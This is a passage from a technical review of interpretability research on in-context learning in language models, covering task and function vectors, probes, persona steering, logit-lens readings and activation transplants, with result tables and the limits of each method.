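| Data | Known-rule subspace suppressed: known rules | Known-rule subspace suppressed: new rules | Other directions suppressed: known rules | Other directions suppressed: new rules |
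|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Values above 100% mean the model did worse than it would have without any context. This can happen because the intervention subtracted more than the whole component. Suppressing random directions produced values of only 2–3%.

Each intervention damages one ability and spares the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the team searched for the other directions by maximising the damage to rare rules and excluded the known-rule subspace from the search. A further test on Markov chains removed that restriction. In the middle and late layers, the directions that mattered most for new rules still overlapped with the known-rule subspace no more than random directions would. Early in training,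 the overlap was five to nine times the chance level, so the model learned the separation.

Geometry also gives a reason to expect some separation. Three task vectors span only a plane, while a Markov chain with six symbols has 30 free probabilities. If a model had to represent every possible chain near that plane, chains with quite different predictions would end up too close together. The paper proves a version of this argument, but the result doesn't imply that the new directions must be orthogonal to the old ones.

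A readout built from known rules can therefore miss a new rule and even return a plausible wrong answer. In the Markov-chain model, the statistics of a new rule predicted its coordinates in the known-rule plane with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The coordinates reflected which known rules the new one resembled. If the same happened in a language model, the readout might identify a made-up rule that changes the vowel of every verb as mostly past tense.

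### Word tasks in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as antonyms and the past tense, along with unnatural variants, such as writing a word twice ("run → runrun") or spelling the answer backwards.

At the best layer of each model, the subspace of the 12 word tasks accounted for 51–70% of the variation in activations from ordinary tasks. In 11 models, it accounted for at most 12% of the variation from the unnatural tasks. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, at 41%. In that model, the subspace also accounted for 38% of the variation from ordinary prose, so the model's activations seem to share a large component whatever the input.

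With five candidate tasks and 20 demonstrations, the largest coefficient always belonged to the correct task and averaged 0.94–0.96. For unnatural tasks, the largest coefficient was only 0.37–0.51.

These results don't show that the coefficients are degrees of belief. After one demonstration, the largest coefficient belonged to the right task about as often as expected by chance in every model. Yet one pair such as "house: maison" is enough to distinguish French translation from antonyms, the past tense, plurals and the countries of landmarks. Either the models had not yet used this evidence, or vectors from prompts with 20 demonstrations are a poor reference for prompts with one.

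A more basic problem is that a fit whose coefficients must add up to 1 returns proportions for any activation. Given an activation from a bread recipe, which involves neither copying nor past tense, it would still assign some share to each. The proportions mean little unless the task vectors account for much of the activation, and even then they need to be checked against the model's behaviour.

### Evidence that adds up

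Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, started from behaviour. Their prompts ask a model whether it would say certain statements, and each demonstration gives the answer that a particular persona, such as a narcissist, would give. The team varied the number of demonstrations, N, and also added a vector for the persona to the model's activations at different strengths, m. They describe the result with one equation:

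log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability for the persona divided by the probability against it. The constant b is the starting value, γ measures the strength of the evidence, and a measures the effect of the vector. The exponent makes later demonstrations count for less. If α were 0.5, 100 demonstrations would count ten times as much as one.

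Because the terms add up, a given vector multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of the number of demonstrations. If that factor is 9, the vector raises a probability of 50% to 90%, but raises a probability of 99% only to 99.9%. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret steering as changing the prior, and demonstrations as providing evidence.

They fitted the four constants to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and predicted its answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. Across five personas, the predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at r = 0.98. The persona's answer was "No" for half of the statements, so the vector can't have worked just by favouring "Yes".

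But the equation treats the probability of the persona's answer as the model's belief, so it doesn't measure the belief independently. The team also fitted it to averages over prompts, which can rise smoothly even if the model switches suddenly on each prompt. The method compares only two options at a time. Steering worked in only one or a few layers and within a limited range of strengths, and in some models it had no clear effect.

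This account also conflicts with the triangle on how distance relates to probability. In the triangle, an activation's position is proportional to probability, so moving from 50% to 90% covers more than four times the distance of moving from 90% to 99%. In the account of Bigelow and colleagues, position is proportional to log-odds, so the two moves cover nearly the same distance, because the first multiplies the odds by 9 and the second by 11.

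The difference would matter for interpreting an ambiguous prompt. Suppose its activation lies 90% of the way from the past-tense vector to the copying vector. In the triangle, copying has a probability of 90%. If position follows log-odds, the probability depends on how certain the model was when it produced the two reference vectors. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 in favor of the corresponding rule in each case, the same position would mean odds of about 250 to 1 for copying, or a probability of 99.6%.

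### Personas

Yan and colleagues applied their method to the same collection of persona statements. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 first-person statements that fit one of three personas, followed by "Another statement about myself:". They then fitted the activation at the end of that line as a mixture of three persona vectors. These are the results for prompts with statements typical of psychopathy:

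| Statements | Coefficient for psychopathy | Variation explained by the persona vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 72% |

The coefficient rises from 1/3 to 0.95, as a degree of belief might. But without any statements, the three prompts are identical, so the method assigns each persona 1/3 by construction. The starting value is therefore not a measured prior.

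The last column shows a bigger problem. The persona vectors account for at most a third of the variation in the activation when the coefficient is between 0.40 and 0.73, which is where a mixture would be interesting.

The coefficient also rises too slowly to be a posterior probability. If each statement made the right persona only twice as likely relative to either alternative, 16 statements would favor it over each by 65,536 to 1, but the measured coefficient was 0.60. Discounting later evidence, as Bigelow and colleagues do, could explain part of this gap, but the result would no longer be an ideal observer's posterior.

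In another test, the team used 32-statement prompts that mixed statements expressing psychopathy with statements expressing interest in science. The psychopathy coefficient rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathy statements, with a correlation of 0.985. The paper presents this as evidence of graded beliefs. But suppose an observer assumed that all 32 statements came from one persona, and that each statement doubled the odds. After 24 statements for one persona and 8 for the other, the surplus of 16 would again give odds of 65,536 to 1, far above 75% confidence. A linear response fits better with an average of the statements' contents, or with a belief about the proportions of the mixture. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from the demonstrations.

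Using questions with yes-or-no answers instead of plain statements made it possible to compare the coefficient with the model's behaviour. As the number of demonstrations grew, the coefficient correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the persona's answer. A high correlation is unsurprising because both quantities rise with more demonstrations, and it doesn't show whether the coefficient is on a probability scale or a log-odds scale.

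All of this evidence from pretrained models is observational, as the paper acknowledges. The team set the coefficients by hand only in its small transformers. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap with a language model that reads stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story's happiness, sadness and four other emotions from 0 to 10. Linear probes predicted these ratings from the activation at the end of the story so far, computed before the model received any question. Adding a vector for an emotion shifted the ratings in the expected direction.

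This shows that a graded position in a pretrained model's activations can affect its answers. It doesn't show that the position represents uncertainty, because a sadness rating of 5 may mean that the model is quite sure the story is moderately sad. Emotions can also occur together, whereas copying and the past tense can't both be the right rule for "buy".

### When no familiar rule fits

A mixture of known rules is a reasonable summary only if one of them is correct. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the evidence starts to contradict all of them. Its task assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each of 16 ordered positions and flips 8% of the labels at random. The known rules are thresholds, which give label 1 to every position from some point upwards. The richer rules are intervals, which give label 1 only between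 two points. If positions 4 to 13 have label 1 and positions 14 and 15 have label 0, a threshold at 4 makes two errors, while an interval from 4 to 13 fits all the labels and predicts 0 for position 16.

The team compared pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair fit every threshold equally well, but only one had a pattern of errors that pointed to an interval. They tested 14 versions of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. With three anomalous positions, the models' predictions moved towards the interval by only 9–43% of the ideal amount. An ideal learner would have moved by more than 80% even if it had initially given intervals a probability of just 0.5%.

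The shape of the response is more revealing, because an ideal learner's predictions change abruptly at the upper end of the interval and the language models' predictions did not. The models' predictions also changed at positions far below that point, as if the threshold had moved. The models apparently fit the errors with the familiar threshold rules. They don't exactly match a learner limited to thresholds, since such a learner would respond identically to both prompts in a pair. The models had presumably also seen intervals in training, so the result is evidence about which rules they applied, not which rules they could represent.

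Li and colleagues also asked the models whether to pay for a predictor that includes intervals. Where paying was the best policy, the models' label predictions had moved towards the interval in 53–65% of cases. Yet ten of the 13 models tested never chose to pay. The rule a model appears to have inferred can therefore depend on whether one measures its predictions or its decisions.

The same paper shows that a readout of evidence can differ greatly from a degree of belief. The team took small transformers trained on both kinds of rules and trained them further on data without intervals. The prior probability of intervals implied by the models' predictions fell from 25% to about one in 25 million. The evidence for an interval could still be decoded from the residual stream, so a probe could indicate strong support for a rule that the model's predictions give almost no weight.

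## How early can the inferred rule be read?

The rule can be read before a disagreement query such as "buy" arrives only if the activations at earlier tokens already encode it. Once "buy" is in the prompt, whether the rule can be read in an earlier layer depends on the order in which the layers compute the answer.

### Readable everywhere, transferable at one token

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a paper from a Google DeepMind team, compares two ways of detecting a task at different tokens. The team used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on three Qwen3 models. Each demonstration consisted of "Q:", an input, a new line, "A:" and an output. The letters, colons and line breaks are the same for every task, so anything that distinguishes the tasks at these tokens must come from earlier text.

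The team trained a linear probe at every layer and format token to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. Each probe used 100 activations per task, with a quarter held out for testing. The team also copied the activation at each format token onto the matching token of a prompt without demonstrations, as Hendel and colleagues had done at the last token. They searched for the best layer separately for each token, so a bad choice of layer is unlikely to explain a failure.

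Once the prompt contained a complete demonstration, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at all the format tokens. The copied activations made the model perform the task when they came from the colon just before an answer, but when they came from other tokens, accuracy was close to zero for most tasks. The exceptions included choosing the first word of a list, where the answer often starts with the same token as the input.

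A classifier can therefore identify a task from the activation at a token even when inserting that activation into another run does not make the model perform the task.

Vocabulary could explain some of the probes' success, since only the capital-city prompts are full of country names. The team therefore trained probes on nine tasks that use the same vocabulary, such as choosing the first, middle or last word of a list, reversing the list or shifting it by one place, and accuracy stayed high. However, these tasks still produce different outputs from the same kind of input, unlike the rules behind a fully ambiguous prompt.

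As the number of demonstrations rose from 0 to 32, the accuracy of the injected transferable vector rose roughly in step with that of ordinary prompting on 12 of the 14 tasks. The vectors also tended to vary less from prompt to prompt in the Gemma models as demonstrations were added. In some Qwen3 models they varied more, so this variation is not a reliable measure of certainty.

The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, such as "snake, gold, indigo → two". With 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half the accuracy of ordinary prompting in all three Gemma models, even though the models themselves had become much better at counting. The team suggests that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single activation may not contain or be able to restart. As with case swapping, a failed transfer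 is weak evidence that the model hasn't inferred the rule.

### Before the query arrives

In these experiments, the vectors came from prompts with dummy queries, so for clear tasks a vector can carry a rule before the model receives the query of interest. Such vectors also form before each demonstrated answer within a prompt. Between these points, the task can still be read but mostly can no longer be transferred.

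The colon after "Q" is one partial exception. At that point, the model has seen the demonstrations but not the new query. Copying the colon's activation onto the same colon of a bare prompt did little, but copying it onto the colon before the answer restored some of the task performance in some models. The activation therefore carries some usable information about the task before any query, although the model doesn't normally act on it at that position.

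The team then tested how closely the readable and transferable information are related. In the largest Gemma model, they trained classifiers on the other format tokens and applied them to the colon before the answer. The classifiers identified most tasks perfectly, but their accuracy was only 75–81% for tasks on word lists, where guessing would give about 3%. When the team kept only the 20 directions in which the transferable vectors varied most, accuracy on the list tasks fell to 35%, while the other tasks were almost unaffected. The two kinds of information therefore overlap least for the list tasks. Many of these tasks share a vocabulary, so they are the most similar to cases where two rules could fit the same prompt.

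### A readable task is not a choice of rule

In all these experiments, each prompt demonstrated one task, which gave the probe a correct label to learn. The prompt "put → put, let → let, cut → cut" has no single correct label, because it fits both copying and the past tense. A probe could easily learn to distinguish prompts like this from lists of antonyms, and might do so at every token, but that would not show whether the model would continue "buy →" with "buy" or "bought".

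A probe trained on clear demonstrations can still misidentify the rule the model has inferred. If the probe has learned to detect repeated words, it would classify the ambiguous prompt as copying even if the model were about to use the past tense. Its output is evidence of the inferred rule only if it predicts how the model responds to queries where copying and the past tense give different answers.

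Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found the same gap between readable and transferable information in individual attention heads. Quirke tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times, and looked for heads whose removal damaged a model's answers to one type of problem more than to the others. A simple classifier could identify the type of problem from these heads' outputs with 76–93% accuracy.

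Removing five heads from a Qwen model damaged its clock arithmetic, and restoring one head's original activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.21, but the rise was 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The head carried something over from the first prompt, but apparently not addition.

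Whether a vector works also depends on the prompt it is used with. In a comparison task, a known function vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A bare "buy →" is therefore a fairer test of a vector than a prompt that already demonstrates another rule. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The failures also don't rule out a transferable state outside the tested heads.

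### When the vector covers only the next step

Even a transferable vector may contain only part of a rule. The Google DeepMind team chained unrelated tasks, such as giving the opposite of one word and then the maker of a product, as in "opponent, iDisk → ally, Apple". The vector taken at the colon before the answer made the models perform the first task but not the later ones. In some tasks that repeat one operation, such as giving the opposites of three words, the effect lasted for several outputs.

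Information about the later tasks appeared at the commas within the answer. When activations from these commas were copied to the matching commas of a bare prompt, the models got the next output right 20–46% of the time, compared with less than 1% for activations from the colon. Copying the comma activations did not fully restore performance either, so the information may be spread over both positions.

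A vector taken at the arrow could fail to distinguish two rules. Suppose one rule copies both words of a pair, while another copies the first and gives the past tense of the second. The prompt "dog, put → dog, put" fits both. The vector may contain only the instruction to copy the first word, which both rules share, and the choice between them may not appear until after the comma.

### What the model may leave until it has a query

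Alternatively, the model may not settle on any rule before it has a query. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes such a mechanism for classification in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts assign arbitrary labels to two classes of sentence, such as "bar" to complaints and "foo" to compliments.

The mechanism works like a lookup table. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads write each sentence's class into the residual stream at the position of its label. At the final arrow, the model computes the query's class, and about ninety heads in the upper layers attend to labels stored with the same class and copy them.

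Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence from the other class. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. In Qwen3-4B, the margin fell by 2.87. They then left the prompt intact and changed only the key vectors at the labels in layers 21–29, which determine how well the labels match an attention query. This alone lowered the margin by 2.35. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, so the margin here depends much more on the sentence's class than on its wording.

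In Si and colleagues' prompts, label 1 goes with positive film reviews and label 0 with negative restaurant reviews. If the heads store only sentiment at each label, the rule is settled before the query arrives. If they store both sentiment and subject, a positive restaurant review matches label 1 on sentiment and label 0 on subject, and the rule is settled only when the model compares the review with the labels. Gao and Gao's prompts each have one intended feature, so their results don't distinguish these cases. The mechanism also can't explain the past tense by itself, because "bought" isn't among the earlier outputs for the model to look up.

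### Right answers in the middle layers

The best-known evidence about depth comes from prompts with false labels. Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets. In the main condition, they consistently replaced every label with a wrong one, for instance by swapping the labels of positive and negative reviews. They used up to 40 demonstrations and 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, and applied the logit lens at the last token of each prompt.

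Even with false demonstrations, the true answer became more likely up to a critical layer. This layer lay between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama 2 7B. Stopping early therefore gave better answers than running the whole model. The table shows average accuracy with and without the late layers in three models.

| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
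|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than chance variation, since the standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points. The direction was consistent, though, and in Llama 2 7B, stopping at layer 19 worked better than running the full model on all 14 datasets.

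Late attention heads caused most of the loss of accuracy in GPT-J. Removing only those heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the other parts of the late layers raised it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues also picked five heads that attend to the labels of earlier inputs from the same class as the query, similar to the lookup heads that Gao and Gao describe. Removing these five reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9%.

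The model's early preference for the true answer probably comes from what it learned about words such as "positive" in training, not from inferring the right rule and then abandoning it. The preference can't come from the demonstrated pairings, because the false demonstrations all fit the rule of swapping the labels and none fits the labels' ordinary meaning. Consistent with this, when Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers no longer did better than chance.

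For an ambiguous prompt, a reading from a middle layer may therefore show the model's default before the demonstrations have had their full effect. The reading is also of an answer, taken after the query has arrived, so it is early only in the sense that it comes from an earlier layer.

Halawi and colleagues mention that Belrose and colleagues replicated the pattern in other models with a trained version of the logit lens. A more recent result needs more caution. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Llama-3.2-1B eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. In layers 9–11, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost every time, but by layer 14 it never did.

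Liu concludes that the model works out the correct answer and then overrides it. However, every query in this measurement described a dog, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" regardless of the input would have scored just as well. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell from about 100% to 49%.

Liu then replaced activations in five layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels, which recovered 89% of the lost probability of "dog". The five layers included 9 and 10, where the lens still favoured "dog", so the one-sided labels had probably begun to influence the model before the lens showed it. This adds to the evidence that readouts into vocabulary can miss information the model uses.

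Gao and Gao's results also suggest that word meaning doesn't always come first. They used meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", and wrote each prompt with the normal labels and again with the labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the influence of word meaning. The influence of the demonstrations was about 2.7–2.9 and that of word meaning about 2.2–2.7, so the two nearly cancelled when the labels were swapped, and the models barely favored either label. In these models, the influence of meaning entered in the late layers, where it competed with the influence of the demonstrated labels.

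### The answer before its label

When a prompt uses arbitrary labels, a model has to solve the problem and express the solution in those labels. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that an inference step first produces a representation of the answer that doesn't depend on the label words, and a verbalisation step then converts it into the right label.

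They tested this by moving activations between two runs. Both prompts ask whether one sentence entails another, but one uses the labels "true" and "false" and the other uses "cat" and "dog". Suppose the first run, on its own query, would answer "true", and the second, on a different query, would answer "dog". The team overwrites the residual stream at the second run's last token with that of the first run, at the same layer. There are three informative outcomes:

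- "Dog" means that the second run has kept its own answer.
- "Cat" means that it has taken over the first run's answer and expressed it in its own labels.
- "True" means that it has taken over the label word as well.

In Gemma-7B, the output mostly remained "dog" when the overwriting was done before layer 18. At layers 18 to 20, the output changed to "cat" in at least 70% of cases with nearly all the label pairs tested. From layer 21, "true" gradually replaced "cat". The other models showed the same sequence. The table gives the approximate layers at which the answer transferred without its label on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

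| Model | Number of layers | Answer transfers without its label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 18–20 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 15–19 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 24–29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 34–52 |

The pattern also appeared in sentiment and topic classification, although the boundary was less sharp with four topics. In some of the four-topic runs, the model produced a related word that was in neither set of labels, such as "science" for a text in the science and technology category. This fits the idea that the transferred activation represents the answer's meaning.

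The activation might instead contain only the first run's query, which the later layers of the second run then solve from scratch. To rule this out, Tao and colleagues used data from Si and colleagues in which the same sentence pairs serve different tasks. In the first run, "true" and "false" might indicate whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, while in the second they still indicated entailment. Inserting activations from the first run often made the second run give the first run's answer, starting at roughly the same layers as before. Only the first run had been given the alternative task, so it must have at least partly solved that task by those layers. This evidence is weaker because the results varied between tasks and Gemma-7B was only 58–71% accurate on the alternative tasks. The prompts also stated the task in an instruction, so the model did not have to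 choose between rules.

These experiments transfer an answer, whereas those of Hendel and colleagues transfer a rule that the model applies to a new query. The two studies suggest that the last token carries the rule in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, although their models and tasks differ. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) describes a similar sequence within one study. Task vectors become more accurate during an initial stage, when the model extracts the task from the demonstrations, and later layers express the answer.

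Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, find a related division between attention heads. Some heads move the model's state towards the part of activation space associated with the task, and others rotate it within that space towards the correct label. Two rules with the same set of labels might differ only in how the second group rotates the state. A readout based on the first group would then not show which of the two rules the model had inferred.

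A technique from research on translation could help show when the model makes that choice. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) blocks attention to the instructions and demonstrations from a given layer onwards. If the model can still translate, it must already have extracted the information it needs from them. In a run that ends in "buy →", one could block attention to the demonstrations from successively later layers and measure the probabilities of "buy" and "bought". Once these probabilities settle, attending to the demonstrations in later layers would no longer affect the choice, at least for this query.

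## When does an extracted vector point to the wrong rule?

A vector can pass the usual tests and still make a model follow a rule that no demonstration showed. The clearest example comes from an August 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B. In each task, the model must shift a month forward by a fixed number of months, from 0 to 11. For a shift of three, the prompt pairs "March" with "June" and "April" with "July", and the correct answer to "November" is "February".

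The experimenters used Todd and colleagues' method to extract a function vector for each shift with each of six sets of input months, ranging from all twelve down to four in a row. Every prompt had the same number of demonstrations, so prompts built from a small set repeated the same few pairs.

All the vectors passed three common checks. The model could perform each shift when it had the demonstrations. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Injecting the vectors into prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy. Even for the worst set, average accuracy over the twelve shifts rose from 8% to 26%.

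The outputs themselves told a different story. With vectors from the smaller sets, the model mostly named a month next to the query, whatever the intended shift. Given "February" and the vector for a shift of five, it would tend to answer "January" or "March" instead of "July". The experimenters measured this with a margin:

margin = share of outputs with the intended month − share of outputs with a neighbouring month

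A margin of +1 means the vectors always produce the intended month, and −1 means they always produce a neighbour of the query month. The average excludes shifts of 0, 1 and 11, because for those the intended month is the query month itself or one of its neighbours.

| Input months | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, hardest shift | Margin of the injected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
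| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

Given the full prompt, the model still performed the intended shift, even on months that never appeared as inputs in the demonstrations. With inputs from January to June, it was right 83% of the time on its hardest shift, yet vectors from the same kind of prompt favoured neighbouring months. Anyone who used those vectors to identify the inferred rule would have mispredicted the model's answers.

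The rise in accuracy hid the problem because accuracy was averaged over all twelve shifts. Without a vector, the model repeated the query month, which is right only for a shift of 0, or one task in twelve. Vectors that produced correct answers only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would reach 25%, close to the measured 26%.

The experimenters tried 672 combinations of vector, injection layer and injection strength, and none gave a positive margin for the sets that had failed.

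They suggest that three distinct inputs leave the task underdetermined, and that naming a neighbour is the closest familiar alternative. This can't be the whole explanation, because a single demonstration such as "January → June" contradicts the neighbour rule. Another of their measurements suggests a different explanation. A shared component made up 80–95% of each of the vectors for the twelve shifts, and only a small correction encoded the size of the shift. If repetitive prompts weaken that correction, the shared component alone might produce some nearby month. The model would then have to get the size of the shift by another route, such as heads outside the function vector. The experiment didn't test this.

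The evidence comes from a forum post that covers only one model and one family of tasks. Unlike the other two sets, the four failing sets are each an unbroken run of months, so low diversity may not be the only cause. Hendel and colleagues' extraction method could not settle the question, because its vectors had negative margins even with all twelve months.

Still, fully ambiguous prompts probably have the same weakness. English has only a few dozen common verbs like "put" and "let", whose past tense is the same as their base form, so a long prompt that fits both copying and the past tense soon has to repeat them.

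The margin is a useful safeguard because it tests the vector on disagreement queries, but it requires the experimenter to know the rival rule. The experimenters thought of the neighbour rule only after reading the outputs. Comparing the vectors with references for the twelve shifts would not have revealed the neighbour rule either, because it was not one of those shifts.

### Rules that stay with the demonstrations

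The month vectors carried part of a task to the last token, but with some rules, very little may reach it. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B strings of random characters, labelled 0 if they had fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. One demonstration can't establish this rule, since "wkc → 0" fits any cutoff above three. The model needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80% accuracy, whereas a single demonstration raised its accuracy at naming capital cities from 0 to 70%.

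The team first injected the last token's activation, as Hendel and colleagues had done. This worked for capital cities, but accuracy on string length stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

They then copied the activations at the demonstrations' labels (each "0" or "1") over those at the labels of another prompt, which had different strings with random labels and so gave no information about the rule. Transplanting activations in the middle layers restored much of the model's accuracy. Zheng and colleagues call these activations distributed rule vectors, because each carries what one demonstration contributes to the rule.

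The table compares the methods on five versions of the classification task. The averaged task vector combines several prompts.

| Label is 1 if | Ordinary prompt | Task vector, one prompt | Task vector, averaged | Rule vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a string of a's and b's is longer than 5 | 78% | 57% | 61% | 66% |
| a string of any letters is longer than 5 | 72% | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| a digit is at least 5 | 64% | 55% | 62% | 60% |
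| y ≥ x, with 8 demonstrations | 57% | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| y ≥ x, with 16 demonstrations | 71% | 55% | 56% | 61% |

The paper reports that rule vectors did better than task vectors on all these tasks, but the averaged task vector did slightly better on digits. Rule vectors also recovered only 43–71% of the ordinary prompt's advantage over guessing. The results therefore support a distributed representation, but they don't show that the labels hold all of it. They also come from a single, early model.

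To find out what the rule vectors contain, Zheng and colleagues erased the directions that encoded string length. This reduced accuracy in the early layers but had little effect around layer 13, where transplanting the vectors worked well. They conclude that the middle layers hold a more abstract form of the rule. Alternatively, some information about length may have remained in directions that their method did not find.

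Gao and Gao's lookup mechanism would produce this pattern, because the last token reads the stored labels only after the query arrives. With a dummy query, the last token would contain the label for that query, while the rule would remain spread over the demonstrations.

This is a particular concern for classification with two competing features, the standard test of ambiguity. In Si and colleagues' prompts, the labels 0 and 1 could stand for sentiment or for subject. A model might strongly favour sentiment even if no single vector at the last token encodes that preference. A null result from that token would then be no evidence about which feature the model prefers.

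The risk may be smaller for sentiment than for string length. A model already has a concept of sentiment and only has to learn which label means positive and which means negative. For length, it has to work out an arbitrary cutoff from several examples. Researchers can check this by extracting last-token vectors from clear demonstrations of each feature. If the vector from clear sentiment prompts doesn't make the model label new reviews by sentiment, researchers can't use the same kind of vector to identify the rule behind an ambiguous prompt.

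### Rules that one vector cannot express

Even if the model has gathered the whole rule at the last token, injection may not be able to transmit it. That is what Dong and colleagues found for case swapping, and their theory that a vector acts like a single demonstration predicts the same for most two-way tasks. These are their results for tasks closer to ordinary language, in the same Llama model:

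| Pair | Vector, first to second | Vector, second to first | Vector, both directions | Ordinary prompt, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |

The model needs a different operation for each direction, and one vector apparently can't encode both. The last row is weaker evidence than the others, because the model scored only 52% with the demonstrations in the prompt.

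These failures can look like uncertainty about the rule, so mixed output after injection is weak evidence that the model was divided between rules in the original run. In the case-swapping task, the model followed one rule without error when given the original demonstrations. With the injected vector, it usually produced the right letter but did not reliably choose the right case. An experimenter who saw "d" and "D" about equally often might mistakenly conclude that the model had been divided between two rules.

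The limit could also bias a comparison between two rules. The prompt "a → A, b → B, c → C" fits both converting to uppercase and swapping case, and the query "D" would distinguish them. A single vector can express the uppercase rule but not case swapping, so injecting a vector would probably not reveal case swapping even if the model had inferred it. Copying and the past tense are a fairer pair because a single vector works for each.

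It is less certain how far the theory applies to real models, because the proofs concern simplified transformers with linear attention. In the 2026 version of their paper, Dong and colleagues also state their conjecture more loosely. They describe the vector as a demonstration "distilled from the original ones", whereas they had earlier specified a linear combination.

If the problem is that one vector equals one demonstration, several vectors should do better. The team tested this on prompts that already contained a few demonstrations, by injecting a different vector at every arrow instead of only the last. The results for two-way tasks in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model were modest:

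| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The additional vectors improved the results by one or two percentage points, about as much as the results varied between repetitions. The results improved each time, as predicted, but the gain is too small to show that several vectors together can carry what a single vector cannot.

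### Tasks with several steps

Most studies of task vectors use short word tasks such as antonyms and capital cities. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested a much wider range in *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They selected 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with example answers, and had language models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each. In every trial, they extracted a vector from a prompt with six demonstrations and a dummy query, then injected it into a run on a new input. They ran the trials on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B.

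Many of these tasks, such as rewriting a sentence in a certain style, have no single correct answer, so another language model scored each output from 0 to 10 for correctness and for format. Its scores agreed closely with one human annotator's on a sample of 50.

In Llama-3-8B, average correctness stayed below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer. The vectors worked best for single-step tasks, such as turning a sentence into a command or translating it into French. They often failed on tasks with several steps, such as sorting a list or classifying several items, although the models could do these tasks when given demonstrations.

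In one of the failures, the task was to categorise the items in a list. Given demonstrations, the model correctly described a banana as a fruit, a pen as a writing instrument and a shark as an animal. With the injected vector, it repeated the three words in different orders. Someone who saw only that output might infer the wrong rule, that the demonstrations were about rearranging words.

Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may have had information about which classes to choose from but not about what each class stood for. When a prompt has two competing features, such as sentiment and subject, the labels are the same whichever feature the model goes by, so the missing information would be what distinguishes the two rules.

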